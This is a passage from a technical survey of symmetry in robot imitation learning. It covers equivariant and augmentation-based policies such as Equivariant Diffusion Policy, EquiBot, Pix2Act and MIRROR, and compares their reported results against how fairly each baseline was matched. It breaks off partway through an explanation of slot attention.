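(a·x + b·y, c·x + d·y)

The demonstration requires a = 1 and c = 0 but leaves b and d open. Averaging any such policy over the four turns gives one of the form

(p·x − q·y, q·x + p·y)

where p = (a + d)/2 and q = (c − b)/2. If the policy has this form during training, the single demonstration requires p = 1 and q = 0, and the hand reaches the object in every direction. In the kitchen example, equivariance to shifts ruled out none of the policies that fitted the data. Here, equivariance to rotation rules out all but the right one.

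### Sharing weights instead of averaging

Averaging runs the network once for every transformation in the group. An engineer can avoid this by writing the policy in terms of p and q from the start. Each weight then appears in two places, and the policy is symmetric whatever values p and q take. Steerable layers share weights in this way throughout a network. If every layer is equivariant, the whole network is too.

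Networks also need nonlinear steps between these layers, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Applying this step to plain coordinates would leave (10, 0) unchanged but turn (−10, 0) into (0, 0), which breaks the symmetry. One solution is to store a number for each direction. If a layer records how far the object lies to the east, north, west and south, the position (10, 0) becomes (10, 0, −10, 0). A quarter turn moves each number along by one place, giving (0, 10, 0, −10). Replacing the negative numbers with zero gives (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0), which still differ only by a shift of one place.

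*Equivariant Diffusion Policy* (Wang, Hart and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement with eight directions, 45 degrees apart, and applies the same subnetwork to the features for each direction. The network is therefore exactly equivariant only to rotations by multiples of 45 degrees.

Other designs handle all 3D rotations. *EquiBot* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) stores features as 3D vectors. Its linear layers can scale and add these vectors, but they can't treat the x, y and z components differently. *SE(3)-Equivariant Diffusion Policy in Spherical Fourier Space* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spherical Diffusion Policy, which represents features as patterns on a sphere, split into degrees of increasing detail. Degree 0 is a single number that rotation leaves unchanged, degree 1 is a vector, and higher degrees can represent patterns with more than one peak.

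| System | Symmetry | Usual name of the group | Main input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIL | Rotations and reflections of the table | O(2) | Depth image centred on the hand |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy | Eight rotations of the table | C8 | Voxels or camera images |
| EquiBot | 3D rotations, shifts and uniform changes of size | SIM(3) | Points on the relevant objects |
| Spherical Diffusion Policy | 3D rotations and shifts | SE(3) | Points on the whole scene |

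Shifts and changes of size are easier to handle than rotations. EquiBot estimates the object's centre and size, measures positions from that centre, and divides lengths by the size. It then multiplies the predicted movement by the size. If a 20 cm wide object needs a 10 cm push, a 40 cm wide object of the same shape gets a 20 cm push. Spherical Diffusion Policy measures positions from the gripper, much like the relative policies in the previous section.

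These guarantees hold only if the input turns when the scene turns. An image from a camera at the side of the table doesn't turn this way, because nearby objects look larger and hide those behind them. Most of these systems therefore combine images from depth cameras into a 3D description, either a point cloud (a set of points on visible surfaces) or voxels (small cubes in a 3D grid).

### What the theory supports

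Elesedy and Zaidi proved that averaging improves a linear model when the target has the symmetry. They compared an ordinary least-squares fit with its average over the group. If the number of examples n is greater than d + 1, the expected reduction in squared test error is

σ²·(dk − m)/(n − d − 1)

where d and k are the numbers of inputs and outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise in the training outputs, and m is the number of independent weights in an equivariant model. The tabletop policy has dk = 4 and m = 2. With 10 demonstrations the reduction is 2σ²/7, while with 100 it is 2σ²/97, about fourteen times smaller. Symmetry should therefore matter most when demonstrations are scarce. With fewer examples than inputs, averaging can also help when there is no noise at all, because the data leave some weights undetermined.

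The proof assumes that inputs are equally likely in every direction, in both training and testing. It therefore covers how quickly a model learns a familiar range of situations, not how a robot trained only on objects to the east handles one to the north. The network's structure guarantees the same behaviour in both directions, but whether that behaviour succeeds depends on what the robot learned and whether the task is symmetric.

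Elesedy and Zaidi also show that any model is the sum of a symmetric part and a remainder that averages to zero, so averaging removes the remainder. This helps if the remainder is noise but hurts if the task needs it, for example because the arm can't reach one side of the table.

### Making a denoising process equivariant

Each step of a diffusion policy subtracts the noise that a network predicts:

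a_{k−1} = α·(a_k − γ·ε(o, a_k, k) + z)

Here o is the observation, a_k is the noisy action at step k, ε is the network's prediction, and z is a little fresh noise. The numbers α and γ follow a fixed schedule.

Wang, Hart and colleagues proved that if the demonstrator's behaviour is equivariant, the ideal noise prediction is too:

ε(g·o, g·a_k, k) = g·ε(o, a_k, k)

Suppose the right movement is (10, 0) and the noise is (2, 3), so the network receives (12, 3) and should predict the noise, (2, 3). After a 90-degree turn, the right movement is (0, 10) and the noise is (−3, 2). The network now receives (−3, 12) and should predict (−3, 2), which are the original input and prediction turned by the same angle. An equivariant network can therefore represent the ideal prediction without learning it separately for each direction.

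*MirrorDuo* (2026), a paper on mirrored demonstrations, points out that the fresh noise breaks the symmetry of the complete process. Yang and colleagues proved that the distribution of final actions still stays equivariant. The two statements are compatible. Gaussian noise is equally likely in every direction, so if the hand passes an obstacle on the left in 70% of runs, it will take the corresponding route in 70% of runs after the scene turns, though any single run may take the other route.

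### What the baselines received

Only one of these comparisons clearly matched the baseline on sensors, augmentation and network size:

| Comparison | Same sensors | Matching augmentation | Similar number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEIL, real robot | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy, main simulation result | No | No | Unclear |
| – additional simulation test | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
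| – real robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EquiBot, against an augmented baseline | Yes | For rotation only | Unclear |
| Spherical Diffusion Policy, main simulation result | No | No | Unclear |

Equivariant Diffusion Policy uses its shared subnetwork eight times in each denoising step, so it does more computation than a network with a similar number of weights that doesn't reuse them this way.

### Learning from fewer demonstrations

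*SEIL* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combines a steerable network with a technique called transition simulation. This technique uses the point cloud to calculate what the robot would see if its hand were slightly off the demonstrated path, and labels that view with a movement back to the path. These examples teach the robot to recover from small errors, as the shifted cars did in the driving research.

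With ten demonstrations per task, a real robot running SEIL succeeded in 93.3% of trials at tidying trash, compared with 20% for an ordinary network. It also did better at putting a block into a bowl (100% against 76.7%) and opening a drawer (100% against 70%). The ordinary network did not receive the simulated transitions, so these gaps reflect the combined effect of the transitions and the equivariance. In simulation, removing either one significantly reduced performance, and Jia and colleagues consider the two equally important.

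The reported result for each simulated training run is the best of eight evaluations. This favours policies whose performance fluctuates, as the ordinary network's did. The equivariant network's performance levelled off within 2,000 training steps and stayed stable. The simulated comparison may therefore understate the benefit of equivariance for someone who can't test many versions of a policy on a real robot.

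Wang, Hart and colleagues provide the most useful evidence, because they tested the same symmetry as architecture and as augmentation. They used 12 tasks from MimicGen, which turns a few human demonstrations into many simulated ones. These are the average success rates:

| Input | Network | 100 demonstrations | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels | Equivariant | 63.9% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| Voxels | Ordinary, with rotated copies | 53.3% | – | – |
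| Voxels | Ordinary | 46.3% | 62.5% | 75.6% |
| Images | Equivariant | 53.7% | 68.5% | 79.7% |
| Images | Ordinary, with rotated copies | 46.2% | – | – |
| Images | Ordinary | 42.0% | 57.8% | 71.4% |

The headline gain of 21.9 points is the difference between the equivariant policy using voxels (63.9%) and the ordinary one using images (42.0%). The voxels came from four cameras and the images from two, and the equivariant policy was also trained on rotated copies of its data. When the ordinary network received the same voxels and rotated copies, the gap shrank to 10.6 points.

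Even that may be generous, because the rotated copies made the ordinary network worse on four tasks. In Kitchen, where the robot cooks on a stove, its success rate fell from 82.0% to 62.0%. If the copies were used only on the tasks where they helped, the ordinary network would average about 57.6%, roughly six points below the equivariant network. Most of this gap comes from three tasks. In Three Piece Assembly, for example, the equivariant network succeeded 37.3% of the time and the ordinary one at most 7.3%. In Stack Three, the ordinary network with rotated copies did better, at 84.0% against 74.7%.

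With voxels, the equivariant policy's advantage over the ordinary network trained without rotated copies shrank from 17.6 points with 100 demonstrations to 2.3 with 1,000, as the theory for linear models would suggest. With images, it shrank only from 11.7 to 8.3. The paper also claims that the equivariant policy with 200 demonstrations beats every baseline with 1,000. This is true of the baselines in its main table, but the ordinary voxel policy reached 75.6% with 1,000 demonstrations, while the equivariant one reached 72.6% with 200.

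The benefit also depended on the type of action. The results above are for policies that predicted absolute hand positions. When policies trained on 100 demonstrations used images and predicted each movement relative to the previous position, the equivariant network led by only two percentage points (35.4% against 33.3%).

On Robomimic, another simulated benchmark, most objects start in nearly the same place each time, so the robot rarely has to apply what it learned in one direction to another. The equivariant policy averaged 90.4% and the ordinary one 87.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

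The real-robot comparison was both fairer and more favourable to equivariance. The two policies used the same voxels and augmentation and had about the same number of weights. Each had 20 trials per task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Equivariant | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an oven | 20 | 19/20 | 12/20 |
| Put a banana in a bowl | 40 | 19/20 | 6/20 |
| Align two letters | 40 | 19/20 | 0/20 |
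| Sweep up trash | 40 | 18/20 | 1/20 |
| Put a hammer in a drawer | 60 | 17/20 | 1/20 |
| Bake a bagel | 58 | 16/20 | 2/20 |

Only the banana and trash tasks used rotated copies, and both policies received them. These two tasks therefore best separate the effect of the architecture from that of the augmentation, and the gaps between the policies are too large to be due to chance in the trials. The results may differ from the simulations partly because these policies had only 20 to 60 demonstrations, while the simulated ones had at least 100.

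Yang and colleagues also found that EquiBot needed less data than an ordinary diffusion policy when the test conditions resembled the training conditions. In two Robomimic tasks, reducing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 25 hurt the ordinary policy much more than EquiBot. On a real laundry machine, EquiBot closed the door in 8 of 10 trials after 10 demonstrations and in all 10 after 50, while the ordinary policy succeeded in 3 and 7 trials, respectively. The ordinary policy was trained without data augmentation in both the Robomimic and laundry machine tests.

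### Poses and sizes missing from the demonstrations

Yang and colleagues tested whether policies could cope with situations that their training examples never covered, which is a different ability from learning from fewer examples. They trained policies with 50 demonstrations for each of three simulated tasks with cloths and boxes, and with 200 for Push T, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They then tested the policies after rotating, enlarging or moving the scene.

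An ordinary diffusion policy did very well in the original scenes but much worse in all the changed ones. With augmentation, it did especially well after rotations, but its performance still dropped sharply when the position changed or when all three changes were combined. EquiBot's performance dropped the least overall.

The augmentation covered all rotations, but it only scaled scenes by a factor of 0.5 to 1.5, while the test scenes were up to twice the original size. Its random shifts were usually small, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the workspace, while the test moved objects much further. The ordinary policy thus did well where the augmentation matched the test and badly where it didn't. The experiment shows that EquiBot can generalize beyond the range of a particular augmentation, but not that it beats an ordinary policy trained with augmentation that covers the test range.

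When Yang and colleagues removed EquiBot's equivariance to rotation, shifts or scale, it performed worse on the cloth-covering task under that same kind of change. This supports their explanation, because the rest of the design stayed the same.

On real robots, each policy learned from 15 videos of a person doing the task, about five minutes in total. Across four variations, including the familiar laundry door and pushing a chair under a new table, EquiBot succeeded in 32 of 40 trials and the augmented baseline in 7. In another task, EquiBot learned from a person folding a 34 by 38 cm cloth, then folded a 140 by 75 cm towel in 6 of 10 trials.

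EquiBot treats the scene as one body that turns, moves or grows as a whole. Its guarantees don't cover one object moving relative to another, which was also the main weakness of MAGICAL's egocentric view. It also depends on a separate program to pick out the relevant objects from the camera image. In the bed-making task, the program sometimes missed part of a folded comforter because the comforter looked like two pieces of cloth.

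Wang, Hart and colleagues tested unfamiliar rotations in the bagel task. The demonstrations showed the oven in three poses, and the robot succeeded in seven of eight new ones. In the remaining pose, the policy chose good positions for the gripper, but the arm's joints could not reach them. The test confirms that the guarantee works in practice, but it does not measure the advantage over the ordinary policy, which they did not run in these poses.

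### More symmetry or a better network

Zhu and colleagues extended equivariance to tilted scenes. They tilted the table in four MimicGen tasks and trained each policy on 100 demonstrations with the same range of tilts as the test. The test therefore measures how well the policies learn a more varied task, not how they respond to tilts outside that range.

| Policy | Level table | Tilt up to 15° | Tilt up to 30° |
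|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical Diffusion Policy | 63% | 49% | 35% |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy | 45% | 20% | 13% |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 18% | 9% | 7% |

The three policies used point clouds, voxels and images respectively, and only the first predicted positions relative to the gripper. Zhu and colleagues also changed parts of their own system, which gives a better idea of the causes. These tests used tilts of up to 15 degrees, with one training run for most versions:

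| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full system, features up to degree 2 | 49% |
| – up to degree 3 | 56% |
| – up to degree 1 | 26% |
| – with absolute actions | 26% |
| – with a limited set of rotations | 35% |
| EquiBot's network with relative actions | 8% |
| Ordinary point-cloud policy in gripper coordinates | 15% |
| Ordinary point-cloud policy | 6% |

The versions with degrees 1, 2 and 3 respect the same rotations, but their success rates range from 26% to 56%, so much of the advantage comes from how much detail the features can hold. EquiBot's network did worse than an ordinary network in gripper coordinates, though this may be because it was designed for scenes with the objects already picked out. Relative actions alone raised the success rate by 23 percentage points.

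More data again narrowed the differences. With 1,000 demonstrations, Spherical Diffusion Policy reached about 60% success, Equivariant Diffusion Policy 44.5% and the ordinary policy 32.5%. Every policy succeeded less often as the tilt increased. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because some surfaces go out of the cameras' view and objects become unstable. The symmetry is only approximate because gravity does not turn with the table.

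Zhu and colleagues report that their system averaged 78% across five tasks on real robots, compared with 17% for Equivariant Diffusion Policy and 7% for the ordinary policy. Each task had 33 to 66 demonstrations. The 78% includes a 90% result on eraser pushing, which required twice as many points in the point cloud. With the standard number of points, the system scored 35% on that task, which would lower its average to 67%.

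### Computing time and the versions of 2026

More general symmetries usually cost more computing time. Zhu and colleagues measured how long each policy took to produce a sequence of actions on the same graphics card:

| Policy | Time | Examples that fit in a training batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion policy | 0.09 s | 64 |
| Equivariant Diffusion Policy | 0.14 s | 64 |
| EquiBot | 0.18 s | 64 |
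| Spherical Diffusion Policy | 0.44 s | 32 |
| ET-SEED, an earlier SE(3) policy | 29.4 s | 1 |

Because these policies produce several actions at a time, the robot can keep moving while it calculates the next sequence. A long delay still makes the first few actions out of date, so EquiBot's controller skips them. But ET-SEED's half-minute delay is far too long for a robot that has to react to a moving object.

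Policies can save time by using fewer denoising steps. Those of Wang, Hart and colleagues used 100 steps in simulation and 16 on the real robot. Flow matching, another way to save time, learns a velocity for each noisy action, which describes how the action should change to become realistic. According to *SAVLA* (2026), the resulting paths can be nearly straight, so a few steps are enough for an accurate result. The symmetry argument stays much the same. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so an equivariant velocity produces an equivariant distribution of actions.

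*Efficient Hybrid SE(3)-Equivariant Visuomotor Flow Policy via Spherical Harmonics for Robot Manipulation* (2026) combines flow matching with features on a sphere. Its tests cover eight MimicGen tasks with 100 demonstrations and three training runs each. The baselines include Spherical Diffusion Policy, a more informative comparison than the ordinary diffusion policy because the ordinary policy uses only camera images.

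*Morphologically Equivariant Flow Matching for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026) applies flow matching to mobile robots with two arms, whose left and right sides mirror each other. It compares three ways to use this symmetry: mirrored training data, a penalty in the loss, and an equivariant network. Averaged over the three methods, sample efficiency in simulation was twice that of a policy without the symmetry, and the improvement was larger on harder tasks. Only the equivariant network guarantees the symmetry on unfamiliar inputs, but the average does not show whether it worked better than mirrored data.

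## Symmetry taught by augmentation, and symmetry that does not hold

An ordinary network can also learn a symmetry, either from transformed copies of the demonstrations or from a penalty on outputs that break it. In the MimicGen tests of Equivariant Diffusion Policy, building the symmetry into the network worked better than adding rotated copies. But augmentation can help more when images and actions share coordinates. With any of these methods, the symmetry may not hold for the task, and the damage then depends on which situations the robot meets.

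### Moving the action into the picture

In MAGICAL, large rotations of a training image would have made the recorded action wrong. *Pix2Act* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by expressing the action as a path in the image.

Their robot has a camera on each side of its gripper and a third that watches the workspace. They chose four points on the gripper's fingers and calculated the path each would trace in each gripper camera's image during a demonstrated movement. A diffusion policy learns to predict these paths. When the policy runs, a predicted pixel in one image defines a line in space on which the point must lie. The other image gives a second line, and the point is where the two lines meet. The average of the four points gives the hand's position, and the directions between them give its orientation.

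Suppose a path ends 40 pixels to the right of the image's centre, at (40, 0). If the image is rotated 30 degrees anticlockwise, the end of the path moves to about (34.6, 20). The rotated image and path form a correct new example, because rolling the camera about its line of sight would have produced them without changing the hand's movement in space. During training, each gripper image gets its own random rotation of up to 30 degrees either way and its own shift of up to an eighth of its width and height.

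Equivariant Diffusion Policy uses a different symmetry, in which the movement turns with the table. In Pix2Act, the movement in space stays the same when a camera rolls. But during use the gripper cameras never roll relative to the hand, so the benefit of these rotations has to be indirect. Huang and colleagues think the rotations make the network respond to local image features.

### How much the augmentation contributed

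On ten MimicGen tasks with 100 demonstrations each, Pix2Act averaged 75.2%, compared with 63.1% for the voxel version of Equivariant Diffusion Policy and 28.3% for an ordinary diffusion policy. Huang and colleagues' results show Pix2Act ahead on seven tasks, level on one and behind on two, although they write that it leads on nine.

These averages don't isolate the effect of the augmentation. The voxel policy used four depth cameras and one gripper camera, while Pix2Act used two gripper cameras, one other camera and no depth. The ordinary policy had the same cameras as Pix2Act, but its score looks low. In the Equivariant Diffusion Policy paper, an ordinary image policy averaged 42.0% on 12 tasks that included these ten.

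Removing parts of Pix2Act gives a better idea of what each contributes. These are success rates in percent on four of the tasks:

| Version | Stack Three | Hammer | Square | Threading | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 94 | 81 | 50 | 52 | 69.3 |
| – no equivariant augmentation | 76 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 51.0 |
| – one joint output network for both gripper cameras | 92 | 80 | 8 | 18 | 49.5 |
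| – relative 3D movements instead of image paths | 88 | 80 | 30 | 24 | 55.5 |
| – absolute 3D movements instead of image paths | 50 | 70 | 18 | 28 | 41.5 |

The augmentation added 16 to 20 points on every task. The voxel version of Equivariant Diffusion Policy averages 55.8% on the same four tasks, so Pix2Act loses its lead on them without the augmentation. Without augmentation, image paths also did no better than relative 3D movements, which suggests that their main advantage is making the augmentation possible.

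Part of the gain may come from ordinary image shifts. The policy predicts paths relative to the gripper's centre in the image, so shifting the image doesn't change the target. The test appears to remove shifts and rotations together, so it doesn't show how much the rotations contributed.

Pix2Act also has a symmetry built into its architecture. It applies the same output network to each gripper camera separately, so swapping the two images swaps the two predicted paths. Replacing this shared network with a joint one hardly affected performance on Stack Three and Hammer but severely hurt it on the two tasks that require precise insertion. The best version therefore combined a built-in symmetry with one taught by augmentation.

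On a real arm, with 20 trials on each of four tasks, Pix2Act succeeded 85% of the time and the ordinary policy 56%. Huang and colleagues then turned the third camera at random during two of the tasks. This did not affect Pix2Act, but the ordinary policy failed at both. They had trained Pix2Act on transformed images from this camera without changing the target paths, which teaches the policy to ignore the camera's viewpoint. But in simulation, removing the third camera altogether lowered the success rate by only 2.8 points, so Pix2Act may also be robust because it hardly uses that camera.

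The method requires two calibrated cameras, and it has trouble when a movement crosses a camera's own plane. Image coordinates depend on sideways distance divided by depth, so they become very large as the depth approaches zero. Huang and colleagues replace each such point with the previous one.

### Between the sampled angles

An engineer can add only a finite number of transformed copies, so a policy might fail at angles between those in the copies. *Symmetries Here and There, Combined Everywhere* (Hadjiloizou, Pérez-Dattari and Jaquier, 2026) provides a small test of this with a simulated robot that has two arms with four joints each and draws the letters C and N at the same time. The policy receives the required rotation, size and mirroring of the letters as numbers and outputs joint velocities.

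Rotating and resizing the letters change where the hands should go, while mirroring swaps the joints of the two arms. To combine these symmetries, the researchers first had to express all of them in terms of joints. Many joint movements produce the same hand movement, so they chose the smallest:

q̇ = J⁺ẋ

Here ẋ is the hand velocity, q̇ is the vector of joint velocities, and J⁺ is a generalised inverse of the matrix that converts joint velocities into hand velocities. They used only copies the robot could physically carry out.

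Rotated training copies were 30 degrees apart, while the test used steps of 15 degrees, so about half the test rotations fell between those in training. These are the average errors:

| Copies used in training | Original letters | Rotated | Rotated and resized | Rotated, resized and mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.203 | 3.841 | 3.008 | 2.804 |
| Rotated | 0.116 | 0.134 | 3.563 | 3.978 |
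| Rotated and resized | 0.127 | 0.137 | 0.094 | 3.635 |
| Rotated, resized and mirrored | 0.184 | 0.172 | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The coarse sampling did little harm. With rotated copies in the training data, the error rose only from 0.116 on the original letters to 0.134 on the rotated ones. The policy received the angle directly, though, and a policy that has to infer it from a camera image might need closer spacing. The test sizes were the same as the training sizes, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy performs at sizes in between.

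Leaving out a whole type of transformation did much more harm. A policy trained on rotated letters failed on resized ones, and a policy trained on both failed on mirrored ones. Covering every combination of 13 angles and six sizes, with and without mirroring, turned five demonstrations into 780. Adding the mirrored copies raised the error on the original letters from 0.127 to 0.184, which was still slightly lower than the error of the policy trained without copies.

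### A penalty for inconsistency

Zhang, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *EquiBim*, use a softer method for robots with two arms. If S mirrors a scene from left to right and makes the matching change to the arms' actions, they add this penalty to the usual imitation loss:

L_sym = ‖π(S(o)) − S(π(o))‖

The penalty is zero if the action that policy π produces for the mirrored scene S(o) is the mirror image of its action for the original scene o. The penalty compares only the policy's own outputs, so a robot that held both arms still in a symmetrical pose would incur none. The policy has to learn the correct action from the demonstrations.

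Zhang and colleagues tested the penalty on eight simulated tasks, with these average success rates:

| Input | Action | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Joint angles | 34.1% | 43.6% |
| Images | Hand positions | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Point clouds | Joint angles | 73.5% | 77.9% |
| Point clouds | Hand positions | 74.5% | 77.8% |

The smallest gain, with images and hand positions, depends on a single task. The penalty raised success at hitting a block with a hammer by 44 points, so success on the other seven tasks fell by about three points on average. Success at handing over a block fell by 15 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that one arm steadies the block while the other does most of the work, so the arms have different roles even when the scene looks symmetrical.

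The penalty can cause problems when, for example, a block is in the exact middle of a symmetrical scene. The mirrored scene is then the same as the original, so the penalty is zero only if the action is its own mirror image. To reach zero penalty, a deterministic policy must make mirrored movements with both arms, even if the demonstrator always picked up the block with the left hand. A policy that chooses an arm at random could still treat the two sides equally.

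Zhang and colleagues also tested the penalty on a real robot, with 50 demonstrations and ten trials per task. In familiar conditions, it raised successes from 14 to 18 out of 30. After they changed the objects' positions or orientations, it raised successes from 5 to 15. The largest improvement, from 0 to 5 out of 10, was in handing over a banana whose orientation they had mirrored, which is the kind of change the penalty directly addresses.

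In another task, the robot hung a drumstick on a rack. The demonstrations on the left were nearly perfect, but 7 of the 25 on the right failed. The penalty raised success under the shifted conditions from 1 to 4 out of 10. Zhang and colleagues think the good demonstrations compensated for the bad ones. But the penalty treats both sides alike, so bad demonstrations on one side could also spoil good behaviour on the other.

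They didn't compare the penalty with training on mirrored demonstrations, which would teach the same symmetry and also supply the correct mirrored action. Their results support using the symmetry but don't show that a penalty is the best way to use it.

### A turned picture is not always a turned table

Rotating the camera image is a bad substitute for rotating the table when the camera looks from the side. Suppose a distant camera looks down at a table from 30 degrees above the horizontal, so that distances away from the camera look half as long as distances across its view. An object 10 cm to the right of the centre appears 10 units to the right, and the hand should move 10 cm to the right. Rotating the image and the action a quarter turn counterclockwise puts the object 10 units above the centre and changes the action to a move of 10 cm away from the camera. But an object that really appears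 there is 20 cm beyond the centre, so the hand would stop halfway to it.

In *MIRROR*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to learn the right transformation from data instead. Their method uses 100,000 recorded steps per task, each with an image, an action, the next image and a reward. As in GAIL, it trains two networks against each other. One transforms the images and actions together, and the other learns to distinguish transformed steps from real ones.

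The transformations have to combine like rotations as well as produce realistic pictures. Liu and colleagues give a counterexample in which a turn by the angle θ changes a number x to x + sin θ. A turn of zero leaves x alone, and turning back undoes any turn. But two quarter turns add 2 to x, while a half turn, which should have the same effect, adds nothing. MIRROR therefore penalizes differences between two turns in a row and the combined turn, along with violations of the other two rules.

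Liu and colleagues then averaged a behaviour cloning policy over the learned transformations, as in the group averaging described earlier, and trained it through the average. They compared this with a hand-designed symmetry that rotates the picture and the horizontal part of the action, and with symmetries from two older learning methods, SymGAN and LaLiGAN. These are the success rates in percent when averaging over 16 transformations, with the overall result for two transformations in the last column:

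| Symmetry | Drawer Opening | Drawer Closing | Cube Dropping | Hammer Lifting | Average | Average with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain behaviour cloning) | 71.4 | 88.1 | 80.6 | 81.8 | 80.5 | – |
| Hand-designed | 64.7 | 86.4 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 79.3 | 78.0 |
| SymGAN | 66.3 | 85.8 | 81.9 | 49.8 | 71.0 | 79.5 |
| LaLiGAN | 65.3 | 73.6 | 84.5 | 61.3 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| MIRROR | 71.7 | 89.8 | 90.3 | 88.7 | 85.1 | 80.2 |

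MIRROR's gain comes almost entirely from Cube Dropping and Hammer Lifting. Averaging several predictions can't explain the gain alone. It can steady a policy even without a valid symmetry, but the other three versions averaged just as many predictions and did worse than plain behaviour cloning overall.

The hand-designed symmetry did less damage than its average suggests. It clearly hurt performance only on Drawer Opening, where the loss of nearly seven points was much larger than the variation between training runs. The badly learned symmetries did far more harm, and the harm grew with the number of transformations. On Hammer Lifting, SymGAN fell from 81.7% with two transformations to 49.8% with 16, while MIRROR's overall average rose steadily.

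If the drawer faces the same way in every recording, MIRROR has no turned drawers to compare with, and Liu and colleagues warn that the transformation it learns may shrink towards one that changes nothing. A symmetry specified by an engineer can add information about orientations missing from the demonstrations, whereas MIRROR can only make better use of the variety they already contain.

The researchers also repeated the simulation with overhead maps of the objects' heights. Turning such a map is nearly the same as turning the table, so the hand-designed symmetry should work much better. But this comparison included only MIRROR and plain behaviour cloning, so it doesn't show whether learning the symmetry is worthwhile when a suitable camera view is available.

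### When a false symmetry does harm

A false symmetry does harm when it links two situations the robot meets and requires the wrong action in one of them. It may do no harm if the transformed situation never occurs. For example, a rotated photograph may show the table's edge running up the picture and the robot's arm entering from the wrong side. The fixed camera never takes such a picture, so a flexible network can assign any action to it without changing how the robot behaves in real scenes. This may be why the hand-designed symmetry did little harm on three of the four tasks, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

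Gravity can cause either kind of mismatch. Tilting a table changes the direction of gravity relative to the table, but turning it about a vertical axis doesn't. Suppose a robot learns to carry a full cup of coffee across a level table. A policy that is equivariant to all 3D rotations will keep the cup parallel to the table, so it will spill the coffee on a table tilted by 30 degrees. In a kitchen where every table is level, the same false assumption does no harm.

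Joint limits may similarly prevent an arm from reaching to the left in a way that mirrors its reach to the right. If the robot can pick up the object on the left only by approaching from above, a strictly symmetric policy has to use that approach on both sides or fail on one. If the object on the left is out of reach, the symmetry constraint makes no difference, because no policy could pick it up.

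### Turning a rule into a preference

Residual pathway priors, from Finzi and colleagues, let the training data override a false symmetry. Each layer of the network has a weight matrix W that is the sum of two parts:

W = A + B

A can contain only symmetric weights, while B can contain any weights. Training adds this penalty to the loss:

‖A‖²/(2σ_a²) + ‖B‖²/(2σ_b²)

A large σ puts only a small penalty on weights. Finzi and colleagues mostly set σ_a² to 100,000 and σ_b² to 1, so the network uses B only for what A can't fit. The preference for symmetry remains even if σ_b is larger than σ_a, because both A and B can produce symmetric weights but only B can produce asymmetric ones.

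In the tabletop example from the previous section, the policy was (a·x + b·y, c·x + d·y), and the only demonstration, with the object at (10, 0), required a = 1 and c = 0. With the settings above, among weights that fit the demonstration, the training objective is lowest at b = 0 and d = 0.99998. For an object at (0, 10), the hand therefore goes almost exactly to the object, as it would with a strict constraint.

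Suppose the arm can reach only 8 cm in that second direction, and another demonstration shows the hand stopping at (0, 8). The soft policy can fit both demonstrations with a = 1 and d = 0.8. A strictly symmetric policy has to use the same value for a and d, and its best compromise is 0.9, which is wrong by 1 cm in each direction.

The soft networks described earlier matched strict ones under exact symmetry on two simulated physics problems: the inertia of an object and the motion of a double pendulum. When Finzi and colleagues broke the symmetry slightly, for example by adding wind to the pendulum, the soft network beat both the strict network and an ordinary one. When they gave the networks the wrong symmetry group, the soft network matched the ordinary one.

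These were regression problems, in which the training data showed how the symmetry failed. Finzi and colleagues also report improvements in reinforcement learning, where simulated robots used rewards to learn to move, although contact forces and rewards for moving in a particular direction broke the symmetry. Neither set of experiments tested imitation. A robot that learns from rewards can discover where the symmetry fails by trying movements, while an imitation learner has evidence of a failure only if a demonstration contains it.

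## Representing scenes as objects

In the kitchen example, an engineer could delete the bowl's position because the input listed the cup and the bowl separately, but a camera image contains no such list. A new tablecloth changes thousands of pixels, and that change may affect everything an ordinary network computes. De Haan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they mixed the inputs of a control task, which left no single number to remove. Object-centric representations build in the assumption that a scene consists of separate things, few of which matter to the task.

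Most of these methods enforce only that objects are represented separately. If the bowl stands directly in front of the cup in every demonstration, a policy that receives their positions separately may still rely on the bowl's position. Separation should help more when the table, the lighting or an unused object changes, because the description of the cup then stays almost the same.

### Global, dense and slot features

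Many robot policies start from a vision network already trained on a large set of images. The most common kind, a vision transformer, cuts the image into a grid of patches, often 14 by 14, and computes a list of features for each patch. The policy can receive these features in three forms.

Global features are a single vector for the whole image, so the cup, the table and the lighting all affect the same numbers. Dense features keep a separate vector for each of the 196 patches, so the policy has to learn which patches belong together. Slots are a small set of vectors, often seven or ten, each describing one group of patches. Ideally one slot describes the cup, another the robot's hand and another the table.

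### How slots divide an image

The usual way to compute slots comes from Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*. The method draws K random vectors, the initial slots, from one shared distribution. It then repeats four steps, three times in the original experiments:

1. **Score every patch against every slot.** If x_i holds the features of patch i and s_j is slot j, the score is M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j)/√D, where k and q are learned linear maps into D dimensions.
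2. **Divide each patch among the slots.** Slot j's share of patch i is A_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il). The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to 1.
3. **Average the patches for each slot.** The average is u_j = Σ_i A_ij·v(x_i) / Σ_i A_ij, where v is another learned map.
4. **Update the slot.** A small recurrent network combines the old slot with u_j.

Step 2 makes the slots compete for each patch, because one slot can gain a larger share only if the others lose some of theirs. In ordinary attention, the weights add up to 1 for each slot, so every slot could put nearly all its weight on the cup and almost none on the table.

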